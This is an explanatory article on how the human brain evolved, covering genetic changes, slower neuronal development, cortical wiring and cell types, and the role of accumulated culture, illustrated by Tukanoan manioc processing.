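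The experiment also had a technical weakness, because the added DNA can land in different parts of the genome in different mice, and nearby DNA can change how active it is. Some of the difference in cortex size could therefore come from the DNA's location rather than the enhancer's sequence. Editing the mouse's own HARE5 would avoid this problem and keep the number of *Fzd8* genes normal.

### Human-specific deletions

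Searches for human accelerated regions (HARs) count changed DNA letters, so they miss sequences that humans lost. Losing a regulatory element can matter as much as altering one, particularly if the element kept a gene inactive.

The consortium found 612 deletions in the human line that arose when two similar repeats recombined and the DNA between them was lost. Chimpanzees had more, with 914. Most of these deletions may have had no effect. The clearest example of a deletion that matters to the cortex is the four-base deletion that gave rise to the working *NOTCH2NL* genes.

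Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos share a deletion that removed certain binding sites for the regulatory protein SOX5 near the gene *CBLN2*. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* reports that this loss raises the gene's activity in the prefrontal cortex, and that mice with the human version of one enhancer have more synapses there. Because chimpanzees share the deletion, it cannot explain how humans differ from them.

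### Rapid change without selection

The case for accelerated regions depends partly on the idea that natural selection favoured the new versions, but several other processes can also speed up change.

When an element loses its function, selection stops preserving its sequence, and mutations build up at the ordinary rate. On the human line, that rate has produced an average of about 0.6 changes per 100 letters, half of the 1.23% difference between humans and chimpanzees. The average HAR has almost three times as many, so loss of function is unlikely to explain most HARs. But researchers choose HARs for their high counts, so some probably passed the threshold by chance.

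Some DNA also mutates faster than the rest. Luo and colleagues found high mutation rates in their fast-changing regions, though not in HARs. They looked for selection by comparing differences between species with variation among living people. A high mutation rate should raise both, whereas selection for new variants should mainly raise the differences between species. The fast-changing regions had more differences between species than expected from their mutation rates, but no extra variation among people.

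Biased gene conversion is harder to rule out. When eggs and sperm form, cells repair mismatches between paired chromosomes, and the repair tends to favour the letters G and C over A and T. Variants with G or C can therefore spread even if they bring no benefit, which looks much like selection. Luo's group found that 5.5% of their regions overlap places where other researchers had predicted this process. The group concludes that selection acted on the set as a whole, but expects that some individual regions changed rapidly because of mutation and chance.

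### A few large changes or thousands of small ones

The HARE5 result fits the idea that a few mutations caused most of the change in the human brain. Regulatory changes can act early in development, and cell division then multiplies their effects. But some healthy people lack *ARHGAP11B* or *NOTCH2NLB*, or carry the older version of *TKTL1*, which is evidence against any single gene having been decisive.

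A large total can also come from many small steps. Suppose that humans have 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and that *n* mutations each multiplied the number by the same factor. Each mutation would then have increased it by:

2.2^(1/*n*) − 1

| Number of mutations | Increase from each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120% |
| 10 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

An experiment with a few dozen mice or organoids could detect an increase of 8%, but probably not one of 0.8%, so a negative result doesn't rule out a small effect. *An ancient enhancer* cites evidence that almost half of HARs are enhancers. The rest have no demonstrated enhancer activity. Some of these may do nothing important, while others may work only in a few cells for a few days or have effects too small to measure.

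Positive results need similar caution. The systematic review found that almost all of 29 individually tested HARs act as enhancers, but researchers had picked promising candidates. Luo's team tested eight fast-changing regions in the embryonic mouse cortex and found that seven were active, but they had chosen regions that already looked accessible in developing brain tissue. They also compared the human sequences with scrambled DNA, so the result doesn't show whether those sequences work differently from the ancestral ones.

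*The gene-regulatory evolution of the human skeleton* reports on six human accelerated regions (HARs) that had fixed human changes and marks of activity. The changes did not alter the activity of any of them. However, fast-changing regions of the kind Luo's team studies were 2.8 times as common as expected among sequences whose activity had changed. These tests covered skeletal regulation, so HARs could still have more influence in the brain.

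*Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* provides some of the best evidence for widespread change in brain cells. It identifies 599 possible regulatory elements that are more accessible in human basal radial glia than in those of chimpanzees and gorillas. A few mutations could account for many of these differences, because a change in one regulatory protein can make many elements more accessible at once.

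Many genetic changes probably made small contributions to the human brain, and some made moderate ones. This fits the gradual growth of hominin brains and the normal lives of people who lack one of the candidate genes. It would also mean that no short list of mutations could turn a chimpanzee brain into a human one. But a long list of mutations does not imply a new design. For example, more than 12,000 variants affect human height, and their only effect on it is to make people taller or shorter.

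## Slower development and longer learning

A delay in making neurons can enlarge a brain without adding new parts, because progenitors have more time to multiply. A delay after birth instead leaves synapses immature for longer while the child is learning. Neoteny is slower maturation that makes juvenile features last longer. Humans differ from other apes in the timing of several steps of brain development, but not all of these differences are delays, and some of the slowness evolved before the human lineage began.

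### Founder cells that change shape later

The cortex develops from neuroepithelial cells, which start out as wide columns. Before they turn into radial glia, they narrow at the end that faces the fluid-filled cavity. Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues (2021), in *An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain*, followed this change in organoids from humans, gorillas and chimpanzees. On day 3, human and gorilla cells had the same shape. By day 5, the gorilla and chimpanzee cells had narrowed but the human cells had not. Human cells resembled day-5 gorilla cells only on day 8, and by day 10 the difference had gone.

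| Average measurement | Human | Gorilla | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner end of one cell, day 5 | 9.4 μm² | 4.5 μm² | 3.6 μm² |
| Surface of the largest cavity, day 5 | 51,000 μm² | 15,000 μm² | 20,000 μm² |
| Area of the whole organoid, day 10 | 168,000 μm² | 85,000 μm² | 81,000 μm² |

Neither human nor gorilla organoids had begun to make neurons on day 5, so the human lead came from the founder cells.

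The human founder cells also divided faster. In films taken between days 3 and 5, a cell cycle lasted 18.8 hours in human cells and 22.1 hours in gorilla cells. If every cell divides in two, one cell grows over a time *t* with cycle length *T* into:

number of cells = 2^(*t* ÷ *T*)

Benito-Kwiecinski's team used a growth model to predict that humans would have 1.9 times as many progenitors and neurons as gorillas. The model gives that ratio if the difference in division speed lasts about five days, by which time one human cell would have become 83 cells and one gorilla cell 43. Over the two days that the team filmed, the gain would be only 30%. The prediction therefore depends on how long human cells keep dividing faster, and the team measured only about 30 cells per species. A 15% difference in speed is compatible with Lancaster's view that division speeds differ little among apes, but its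 effect compounds with every round of division.

The gene *ZEB2* seems to control when the cells narrow. Its activity peaked on day 5 in gorilla organoids and on day 10 in human ones. When the researchers switched it on early in human organoids, the cells narrowed early too, and by day 10 the organoids covered 34% less area. That closed about two thirds of the gap to gorilla organoids. In human cells with only one working copy of *ZEB2*, the sheets of founder cells grew larger. These experiments show that *ZEB2* can cause a size difference like the one between human and gorilla organoids, at least in the first days of growth.

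*ZEB2* also contains several human accelerated regions, which makes it a good candidate for a regulatory change. But the team altered when the gene was active and left those regions unchanged, so the DNA change behind the delay is still unknown. More delay is not always better, since people with only one working copy of *ZEB2* have Mowat–Wilson syndrome, which involves a range of brain defects.

### A few more minutes in metaphase

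Mora-Bermúdez, Badsha and colleagues (2016), in *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors during cerebral cortex development*, filmed dividing apical progenitors in human fetal tissue and in organoids about 30 days old. Human cells took about five minutes longer than chimpanzee cells to line up their chromosomes and begin separating them. The extra time came from metaphase, the stage when the chromosomes are lined up just before the cell pulls them apart. Metaphase lasted 40–60% longer in human cells. Orangutan cells resembled chimpanzee cells, so the change probably occurred in the human lineage, though the team filmed only 16 orangutan cells.

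The difference in metaphase length was no longer statistically significant by day 52, and it did not appear in the stem cells from which the organoids grew. Longer metaphase therefore seems limited to the early period when progenitors mostly multiply.

Five minutes is too short to slow development noticeably. At 52 to 54 days, the cell cycle lasted 46.5 hours in human progenitors and 43.8 in chimpanzee ones. S-phase, when a cell copies its DNA, differed more, taking 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) mistakenly gives these hours as the length of metaphase.

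The extra minutes may instead make chromosome segregation more accurate. *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors in modern human than Neanderthal* traces part of the lengthening to protein changes in modern humans. Neanderthals lacked these changes but had equally large brains.

Mora-Bermúdez's team found a more direct sign of delay in the mix of cells. At 52 to 54 days, the share of one type of progenitor that is about to make neurons was nearly twice as high in chimpanzee organoids as in human ones. More of the human progenitors were apparently still multiplying, an effect Real and colleagues also attribute to *NOTCH2NL*. The organoids were very similar in most other respects, so at this stage the human cortex looks like an ape cortex developing with slightly different timing. Of the genes that distinguish human progenitors from human neurons, 94% showed no difference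 in activity between the species.

### Neurons that mature at their own pace

New neurons still have to grow branches and form synapses. Forming synapses takes 5–10 years in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice, according to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (Libé-Philippot, 2025). Much of this pace comes from the neurons themselves. When researchers transplanted human, chimpanzee and mouse neurons into the mouse cortex, each kind matured at its own speed.

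One cause of slow human brain development is *SRGAP2C*, a partial copy of the gene *SRGAP2A* that arose two to three million years ago. The original protein helps synapses to mature and limits how many a neuron has. *Inhibition of SRGAP2 Function by Its Human-Specific Paralogs Induces Neoteny during Spine* (Charrier, Joshi and colleagues, 2012) showed that the human-specific protein binds to the original and blocks it. *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) showed that the cell then breaks down the joined proteins, which leaves less of the original.

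Mice have no *SRGAP2C*, so researchers can add it and see what changes. *SRGAP2 and Its Human-Specific Paralog* (Fossati, Pizzarelli and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened when the gene was put into neurons of the mouse cortex before birth. At 21 days, these neurons had about 75% more inhibitory synapses, which make the receiving neuron less likely to fire, per length of dendrite. The synapses were also about 20% smaller than those in ordinary neurons, which had already finished growing. They reached normal size in adulthood, and their number stayed high. Excitatory synapses, which make firing more likely, changed in a similar way, so the neurons kept their balance between the two.

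Humans have a second partial copy, *SRGAP2B*, which differs from *SRGAP2C* by only a few letters of DNA. Schmidt's team added each copy to mouse neurons and measured dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory signals. Both copies gave young mice more spines, and smaller ones, but only *SRGAP2C* kept the number high in adults. This may explain why the number of *SRGAP2B* copies varies from person to person, while the number of *SRGAP2C* copies hardly varies.

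Experiments suggest that the two genes are necessary for the slow pace. In work that Libé-Philippot describes, researchers reduced the activity of both genes in human neurons and transplanted the cells into mice. After 18 months, the neurons had as many synapses per length of dendrite as neurons in children aged five to ten.

The same work connected the delay to *SYNGAP1*, a gene that slows synapse maturation in all mammals. Its protein competes with SRGAP2A at the synapse. The human-specific genes remove SRGAP2A, so more SYNGAP1 collects there and the synapse matures later. Losing one copy of *SYNGAP1* makes synapses mature earlier and can cause intellectual disability and autism. In *SYNGAP1 deficiency disrupts synaptic neoteny in xenotransplanted human cortical neurons in vivo*, Vermaercke, Iwata and colleagues (2024) transplanted human neurons with this defect into mice. These neurons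 formed synapses faster than normal human neurons and responded to visual stimuli months earlier.

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, tested *SRGAP2C* in a primate. They bred macaques with the gene and scanned four of them repeatedly between 3 and 36 months of age, along with four ordinary macaques. The altered monkeys' brains were smaller at three months but were still growing at 36 months, after the others' brains had reached their peak size. Two altered monkeys examined at about two years also had less mature synapses than two controls. The altered monkeys weighed less as infants, which could account for some of the early difference in brain size, and the gene did not delay every region equally. Still, the result agrees with those from mice.

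### Energy supply and chemical marks

The energy supply from a neuron's mitochondria also helps set the pace of its development. Iwata and colleagues (2023), in *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development*, compared human and mouse neurons of known age. The human mitochondria developed more slowly and were less active. When the team stimulated them, the human neurons matured weeks ahead of schedule. Slowing the mitochondria in mouse neurons delayed those cells' development.

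*An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri et al., 2024) describes a mechanism that slows a neuron's maturation and acts before the neuron forms. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA, or on the proteins that package it, that affect how active genes are. In human progenitors, certain enzymes place marks that hold back the genes a mature neuron will need, and this barrier weakens only gradually. The researchers grew human neurons that all formed at about the same time and briefly blocked some of these enzymes while the cells were still progenitors. The resulting neurons matured faster, although the treatment had ended before they formed.

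Neither experiment shows what changed after the human and chimpanzee lines split. A difference between humans and mice could have arisen at any time in the past 90 million years or so, and chimpanzee neurons may have much the same brakes. Benito-Kwiecinski's team compared human organoids with gorilla ones and found that, by day 25, the activity of genes for building synapses was rising more steeply in the gorilla organoids.

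Libé-Philippot suggests that having several brakes makes slow development more reliable, since a fault in one would not necessarily disrupt the whole schedule. There may be other brakes still to find. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* (2026) lists six more genes with human-specific variants whose effects on spines are unknown.

### Pruning and myelination in childhood

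Pregnancy lasts about 38 weeks in humans and 35 in chimpanzees, according to Changeux and colleagues, so the large differences in developmental timing come after birth. The human brain can keep growing for 15 years or longer. Late in childhood it begins to lose more synapses than it forms, a process called pruning, and synapses in the prefrontal cortex are still reorganising in a person's twenties.

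*Synaptogenesis and development of pyramidal neuron dendritic morphology in the chimpanzee neocortex resembles humans* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on chimpanzee synapses. Bianchi's group examined four areas of the cortex in chimpanzees of different ages and found that synapses were densest at three to five years. Synapse density peaks in early infancy in macaques and in mid-childhood in humans. In chimpanzees, as in humans, prefrontal neurons grow their branches later than neurons in sensory and motor areas. The group concludes that much of the delay evolved before the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

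Humans and chimpanzees differ more clearly in myelination, the wrapping of axons in a fatty sheath that speeds up their signals. In *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution*, Miller and colleagues (2012) measured sheathed axons in the brains of 20 chimpanzees and 33 humans. Chimpanzees reached adult levels of myelin at about the time of sexual maturity. Humans gained myelin more slowly in childhood and were still adding it after late adolescence.

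### Does a longer plastic period mean more learning?

Many researchers think humans learn so well because they develop slowly. Experience helps determine which synapses survive and how strong they become, and the longer synapses stay immature, the more experience can shape them. Changeux and colleagues add that a long childhood gives a child much more contact with its physical, social and cultural surroundings. On this view, slower development could produce much of the gain in ability that a new design would, because the same circuits would end up holding more of what the child had encountered.

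Some animal results fit this idea. Changeux and colleagues cite rhesus monkeys that carried the human version of the gene *MCPH1*. The monkeys' neurons matured and gained myelin later than usual, and their working memory was better. Meng's macaques were better than ordinary ones at planning and carrying out movements. Mice with *SRGAP2C* also learn better.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the delay. *SRGAP2C* both slows synapse development and permanently increases the number of synapses, so the improvement could come entirely from the extra connections. *SRGAP2B* could help separate the two effects because it delays spine development in young mice without adding spines in adults. If mice with only *SRGAP2B* also learned better, the delay would be the likelier cause. Similarly, neurons that lack one copy of *SYNGAP1* mature too early, but their synapses also change abnormally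 in response to activity, which alone could impair learning.

Evolution seems to have sped up some steps of human brain development while slowing others. Human founder cells divide faster than a gorilla's, and Charrier's team found that *SRGAP2C* helps young mouse neurons reach their places in the cortex sooner. The gene *LINC00662*, which a viral insertion helps to silence in chimpanzees, appears to promote maturation in human neurons.

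Slow growth may also be a by-product of size. Mice, macaques and humans rank in the same order by brain size and by how long their synapses take to form, so comparing these three species cannot show whether slow growth evolved independently of size. The transplants rule out the possibility that the size of the surrounding brain directly sets the pace, because human neurons still develop slowly in a mouse's small brain. But slower neurons could have evolved because a large brain takes longer to connect, in which case the extra time for learning was a side effect of having more neurons.

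If chimpanzee synapses peak at three to five years, the timing of synapse formation can explain only part of the difference between the two species. Late myelination is a better candidate. However, Miller's group measured when axons gained their sheaths and did not measure learning. A longer childhood also helps only if the child has something worth learning from others.

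## Wiring, cell types and the properties of single neurons

More neurons and a longer childhood could improve an ape brain without changing its design. A new design would have to appear in the brain's connections, its cell types or the way each neuron works. Researchers have found clear differences between humans and chimpanzees in the strength of connections, but almost none in the cell types of the cortex. They know too little about the electrical behaviour of chimpanzee neurons to compare them with human neurons.

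### The arcuate fasciculus

The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of axons that links language areas in the frontal lobe to those in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. One branch goes to the superior temporal gyrus, the top fold of the temporal lobe, and helps people repeat what they hear. Another goes to the middle temporal gyrus, the fold below, and helps them process word meaning and grammar.

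Researchers trace such bundles with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along axons than across them, so software can follow the easiest direction from point to point and draw estimated paths, called streamlines. The method can miss real connections or produce false ones where fibres cross.

For years, most scans suggested that only humans had the lower branch of the arcuate. *A comprehensive atlas of white matter tracts in the chimpanzee* describes the chimpanzee arcuate as ending in the superior temporal gyrus. A connection that no other ape had would have been good evidence for a new design.

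Researchers found the lower branch in chimpanzees once they had sharper images. In *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos. Their images had a resolution of 0.5 mm, compared with 1.8 mm in some earlier scans of living animals, so each point covered about one forty-seventh of the volume. They found the lower branch in eight of the chimpanzees with a conservative tracing method, and in all 20 with a more sensitive one.

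| | Chimpanzees | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger branch, left side | upper, by 14.3 times | lower, by 6.3 times |
| Stronger branch, right side | upper, by 45.3 times | lower, by 2.5 times |
| Lower branch stronger on the left than on the right | 11 of 17 | 19 of 20 |

The ratio between the two branches therefore differs between the species about 90-fold in the left hemisphere (14.3 × 6.3) and about 110-fold in the right. Streamline counts are a rough measure of connection strength, but errors in them are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Becker and colleagues conclude that evolution strengthened an existing connection. The bundle as a whole is much older than the apes, since *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* reports a counterpart in marmosets.

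A larger cortex does not seem to explain the change by itself. Eichert, Verhagen and colleagues (2019), in *What is special about the human arcuate fasciculus?*, compared humans with macaques and found that the human bundle reaches further than the expansion of the cortex would predict. Some of the difference between humans and chimpanzees could come from experience. The lower branch was stronger on the left in eight of nine zoo chimpanzees but in only two of six wild ones, though these groups are too small for a firm conclusion. Decades of using language may also have strengthened the connection in human adults.

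### Maps of the whole cortex

A study of one bundle could miss larger changes elsewhere. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) described every point on the cortex by how strongly it connects to each of 18 bundles that humans, chimpanzees and macaques share. For each human point, they looked for the most similar point anywhere in the other species' brains. If even the best match is poor, the human combination of connections is unusual.

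The middle temporal gyrus differed most between humans and chimpanzees, mainly because of the arcuate fasciculus. In humans, a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which people use to think about others' beliefs, had strong input from a second bundle that hardly reaches the corresponding area in chimpanzees. Part of the upper frontal lobe had unusually strong links to the parietal lobe. Bryant and colleagues argue that no single change explains human abilities. They used the coarser kind of chimpanzee scan, so some connections that looked absent may only be weak.

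The same caution applies to counts of connections that only humans have. *Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2019) counted a connection as human-specific if it appeared in at least 60% of 57 people and in none of 20 chimpanzees. It found 33, or 5.9% of the human total, and nine of them linked language regions. Only three connections appeared in chimpanzees alone. *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics* reports 23 human-specific connections and six chimpanzee-specific ones, so the numbers depend on the analysis.

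The connections shared by both species also changed in importance. Ardesch's team measured each connection's centrality, roughly the share of the shortest routes between brain regions that pass through it. Connections between areas that combine information from several senses were about 17% more central in humans, while those between primary areas, which handle basic sensation and movement, were 42% less central. The shift was selective rather than uniform across connections. But the overall pattern of connection strengths was similar in the two species, with a correlation of 0.69.

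### How growth could rewire a brain

Changeux and colleagues propose that many differences in wiring follow from size alone. Their connectomic hypothesis, named after the connectome, the complete map of a brain's connections, starts from the observation that the number of synapses per neuron stays roughly constant as brains get larger. If every synapse of a neuron goes to a different partner, the chance that one randomly chosen neuron connects to another is:

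chance of a connection = synapses per neuron ÷ number of neurons

If each neuron has 10,000 synapses, the chance that one neuron connects directly to another chosen at random is about 1 in 740,000 in a chimpanzee cortex of 7.4 billion neurons and 1 in 1.6 million in a human cortex of 16.3 billion. To match the chimpanzee's chance of connection, each human neuron would need about 22,000 synapses. The human cortex would then have almost five times as many synapses as the chimpanzee's, and the brain would need room for the extra axons.

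A larger brain is therefore more sparsely connected. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so the network tends to divide into modules, which have many connections within them and few between them. Changeux's group argues that this separation lets areas specialise, and that a larger cortex has room for more stages of processing between the senses and the areas that combine their signals. They cite simulations in which modular networks stored more sequences, and retained them for longer, than randomly wired ones. If the same holds for brains, growth alone could have improved human memory for sequences.

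Ardesch's team found a modularity of 0.463 in humans and 0.457 in chimpanzees, a difference of just over 1%. This difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts but seems too small to explain a large gain in memory. The comparison is not decisive, because it used the same set of regions for both species and could not detect extra areas or changes in wiring between individual neurons.

The number of cortical areas is another uncertain point. The hypothesis draws on a prediction that the number of modules grows with the square root of the number of neurons. Humans have about 9.6 times as many cortical neurons as macaques, so they should have about 3.1 times as many areas. The maps that Changeux and colleagues cite show 129 areas in macaques and just over 180 in each human hemisphere, only 1.4 times as many. Differences in how the maps were drawn may explain part of the gap. Changeux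 and colleagues call many aspects of the hypothesis speculative.

The hypothesis blurs the distinction between scale and architecture. If a brain's architecture is the rule by which it grows, such as "give each neuron about 10,000 synapses, mostly with its neighbours", then humans and chimpanzees could have the same architecture. If it is the finished wiring diagram, then their architectures differ. Unlike a brain, a simple artificial network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer can grow while keeping its density of connections at 100%, so it avoids this ambiguity.

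Genes specify rules for growth and not individual synapses, so the growth rule matters more than the detailed wiring in explaining how the human brain evolved. An increase in brain size could therefore have changed the wiring without many further mutations. But the selective strengthening of the arcuate fasciculus suggests that the rule also changed, at least in places. The evidence on connections favours an old plan with important adjustments over either a new circuit or simple enlargement.

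### Shared cell types with different gene activity

New kinds of neuron would be a clearer change of architecture. To look for them, researchers extract nuclei from brain tissue, read the RNA in each one to see which genes are active, and group nuclei with similar patterns. In *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023) did this with more than 570,000 nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets.

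The team identified 57 cell types, and all five species had every one. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had them in nearly the same proportions and in the same layers, while marmosets had up to five times as many of some neurons. Sorting the cells more finely gave 151 groups in humans and 109 in chimpanzees, but the team had taken extra human samples, which makes rare groups easier to find. Lancaster mentions one remaining candidate for a human-only type, the rosehip neuron, which researchers had so far compared only with mouse cells.

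Proportions may have changed more in other parts of the brain. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* cites a finding that the human striatum, a deep structure involved in movement and habits, has more of one type of neuron than the striatum of African apes. These neurons contain an enzyme for making dopamine. Cell types could also differ early in life, but infant ape tissue is scarce. The 2026 paper *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks* had samples from only two infant chimpanzees.

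The activity of genes within the shared types changed more. Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas, yet Jorstad's team found that their neurons resemble gorilla neurons more closely. This suggests that neurons changed unusually fast on the human line. Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*, used gorillas to divide the difference between humans and chimpanzees into two parts:

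change on the human line = (HC + HG − CG) ÷ 2

Here HC is the difference in gene activity between humans and chimpanzees, HG between humans and gorillas, and CG between chimpanzees and gorillas. If these were 10, 12 and 8 units, the human line would account for 7 of the 10 units and the chimpanzee line for 3.

In most comparisons between species, common types of neuron had changed less than rare ones. The human line was an exception, mainly because of its most common neurons, the intratelencephalic neurons of layers 2 and 3, which carry signals between cortical areas. Their gene activity varies less between people than that of any other type the study measured. It should vary a lot if natural selection had simply stopped preserving it, so Starr and Fraser think selection favoured the change.

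Many of the genes that became less active in these neurons are linked to autism. To rule out effects of diet, age or upbringing, Starr and Fraser used organoids grown from fused human and chimpanzee stem cells, in which both species' genes share the same surroundings. Of 32 autism-linked genes whose activity had changed on the human line, 27 were less active in their human version. Starr and Fraser suggest that the lower activity may have slowed brain development, helped with language or compensated for some other change, but they have no direct evidence for any of these. Their ape samples came from four to seven animals per species, and the comparison with gorillas reused data from Jorstad's team, so it does not independently confirm the faster change.

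This leaves little support for a new design at the level of cell types. The fast-changing neuron is an old type with altered gene activity. But many of the altered genes act at synapses, so the same cell types could process signals differently.

### What a human neuron can compute

Lancaster reports that human cortical neurons have longer and more branched dendrites than chimpanzee neurons in every area researchers have examined. Human neurons also developed more complex dendrites than chimpanzee neurons in transplant experiments. A larger dendrite has room for more synapses, so the number of synapses per neuron may not be quite as constant as the connectomic hypothesis assumes.

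Dendrites can also do some computing. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from human neurons in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They found electrical spikes in the dendrites that were strongest when the input just reached the threshold and weaker when the input was stronger. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs alone but hardly at all to both together.

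A standard artificial unit cannot do this. Suppose it responds when the total of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold θ, which is zero or more. To respond to each input alone, it needs weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that satisfy:

*w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ

It follows that *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ, so the unit must also respond to both inputs together. An artificial network needs at least one more unit to solve the problem. Gidon's team showed that a single human neuron could in principle solve it, but not that the brain uses neurons this way.

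Human neurons may also be unusual in their density of ion channels, the pores that let electric charge cross a neuron's membrane. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues measured large neurons from the cortex of ten mammal species. In nine of them, channel density rose regularly with neuron size. Human neurons had a far lower channel density than this pattern predicted, which might save energy for other uses.

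Humans were the only apes among the ten species. Their closest relative in the sample was the macaque, whose line split from the human line more than 20 million years ago, so chimpanzees may have the same low density. Researchers lack matching recordings from adult chimpanzee cortex because surgeons regularly remove living brain tissue from people but not from chimpanzees. Neurons grown from chimpanzee stem cells are only a partial substitute because they are immature. Human neurons may well compute in a new way, but nobody can yet tell whether chimpanzee neurons do the same.

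### FOXP2, NOVA1 and single-gene explanations

The gene *FOXP2* was once the best-known candidate for a single genetic change that made language possible. Interest began with a London family in which about half the members, over three generations, had severe difficulty coordinating the rapid mouth movements that speech requires. Many of those affected also had trouble with grammar. In 2001, geneticists traced the disorder to a change of one DNA letter in one of the two copies of *FOXP2*.

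The family's disorder shows that normal speech needs two working copies of *FOXP2*, but not that a change in the gene created speech, since damage to any essential part of an old system can disable a newer ability that depends on it. Mice, macaques and chimpanzees all have the gene, and its protein controls the activity of many other genes.

A year later, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues found that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids, both of which changed on the human line. They also reported signs of a selective sweep, in which a helpful variant spreads so quickly that it carries neighbouring DNA with it and reduces variation there. They dated the sweep to within the last 200,000 years, close to the origin of modern humans, which made a sudden genetic origin for language seem plausible.

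Enard's team edited the two changes into mice to find out what they do. Neurons in the striatum grew longer dendrites, their synapses weakened more readily in response to certain patterns of activity, and pups made slightly different calls. In a later experiment, edited mice turned a newly learned maze route into a habit more quickly. Faster habit formation might help a child learn the movements of speech, but the mice gained nothing like language.

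Later evidence contradicted the claim of a recent origin. In 2007, researchers found both amino-acid changes in Neanderthal DNA, which suggested that the changes were older than modern humans. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no sign of the sweep in a much larger and more varied set of genomes. The original study had included only 20 people, few of them African, and the mixture of populations had produced a misleading signal. Selection could still have favoured the changes much earlier, because traces of a sweep fade with time.

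*NOVA1* is a more recent candidate. Its protein helps neurons process the RNA copies of their genes, and the version in almost all living people differs by one amino acid from that of Neanderthals. In 2025, Robert Darnell's group at Rockefeller University put the modern human version into mice and found changes in the calls of both pups and adult males. Unlike the *FOXP2* changes, this one could help distinguish modern humans from Neanderthals. But the experiment is only weak evidence about language, because children have to learn language from others and mice do not learn most of their calls that way.

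## Language and accumulated culture

Children learn language, cooking, toolmaking and arithmetic from other people. Some researchers therefore think that much of the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees comes from the knowledge available to learn, and less from differences between their brains.

Many animals have culture in the sense that they pick up habits from one another. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes cumulative culture as a population's continual addition of innovations to its skills and knowledge. Each generation starts from what the last one achieved, and the results eventually go beyond what one person could have invented.

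### Making manioc safe to eat

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil. Bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon deal with this, in a book chapter that forms the basis of the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*:

1. Scrape and grate the roots.
2. Wash the pulp to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid.
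3. Boil the liquid to make a drink.
4. Leave the fibre and starch to stand for two days.
5. Bake them.

Someone working alone would probably stop at boiling the manioc roots, which removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. But *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling whole roots or pieces usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. Slow poisoning can damage the nerves and paralyse the legs, but only after years of eating food that tastes fine. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on manioc, so a woman who dropped the later steps would save time and might never connect the change with her family's illness.

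Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who copy faithfully, even when they do not understand why a method works. He cites experiments in which children and adults copied pointless steps for opening a puzzle box, even after experimenters told them not to.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin agree that the technique would be hard for one person to invent, but doubt that it depends on blind copying. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, and the two-day wait takes no effort. Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relies on, told them that the wait also gives the bread a taste and texture that people prefer. The Tukanoans may have acquired that preference by growing up with the bread, so copying could still have come first. Either way, the example remains good evidence that knowledge accumulates.

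The history of cassava in Africa supports this. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the crop arrived there in the 17th century without the Amazonian technique, and cyanide poisoning still occurs. Ignorance is not the only cause. The doctor Hans Rosling traced a 1981 outbreak to farmers who knew how to process the root but were too hungry to wait three days.

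### How culture could select for better learners

Henrich argues that accumulated knowledge also changed the brain. Once a group knows how to find food or make clothes, people who learn these skills well have more surviving children, and genes for better learning spread. Better learners then retain and add more knowledge, which makes learning even more valuable. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) gives a well-documented recent case of culture changing genes, in which several herding populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults.

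A simplified calculation shows how much difference better learners could make. Suppose that a technique has *n* steps, that a learner copies each step correctly with probability *p*, and that one mistake ruins the result. If each expert teaches *k* learners, the technique survives only if each expert produces at least one new expert on average:

*k* × *p*^*n* ≥ 1

With two learners per expert, the limits are as follows.

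| Chance of copying each step correctly | Longest technique that survives |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps |

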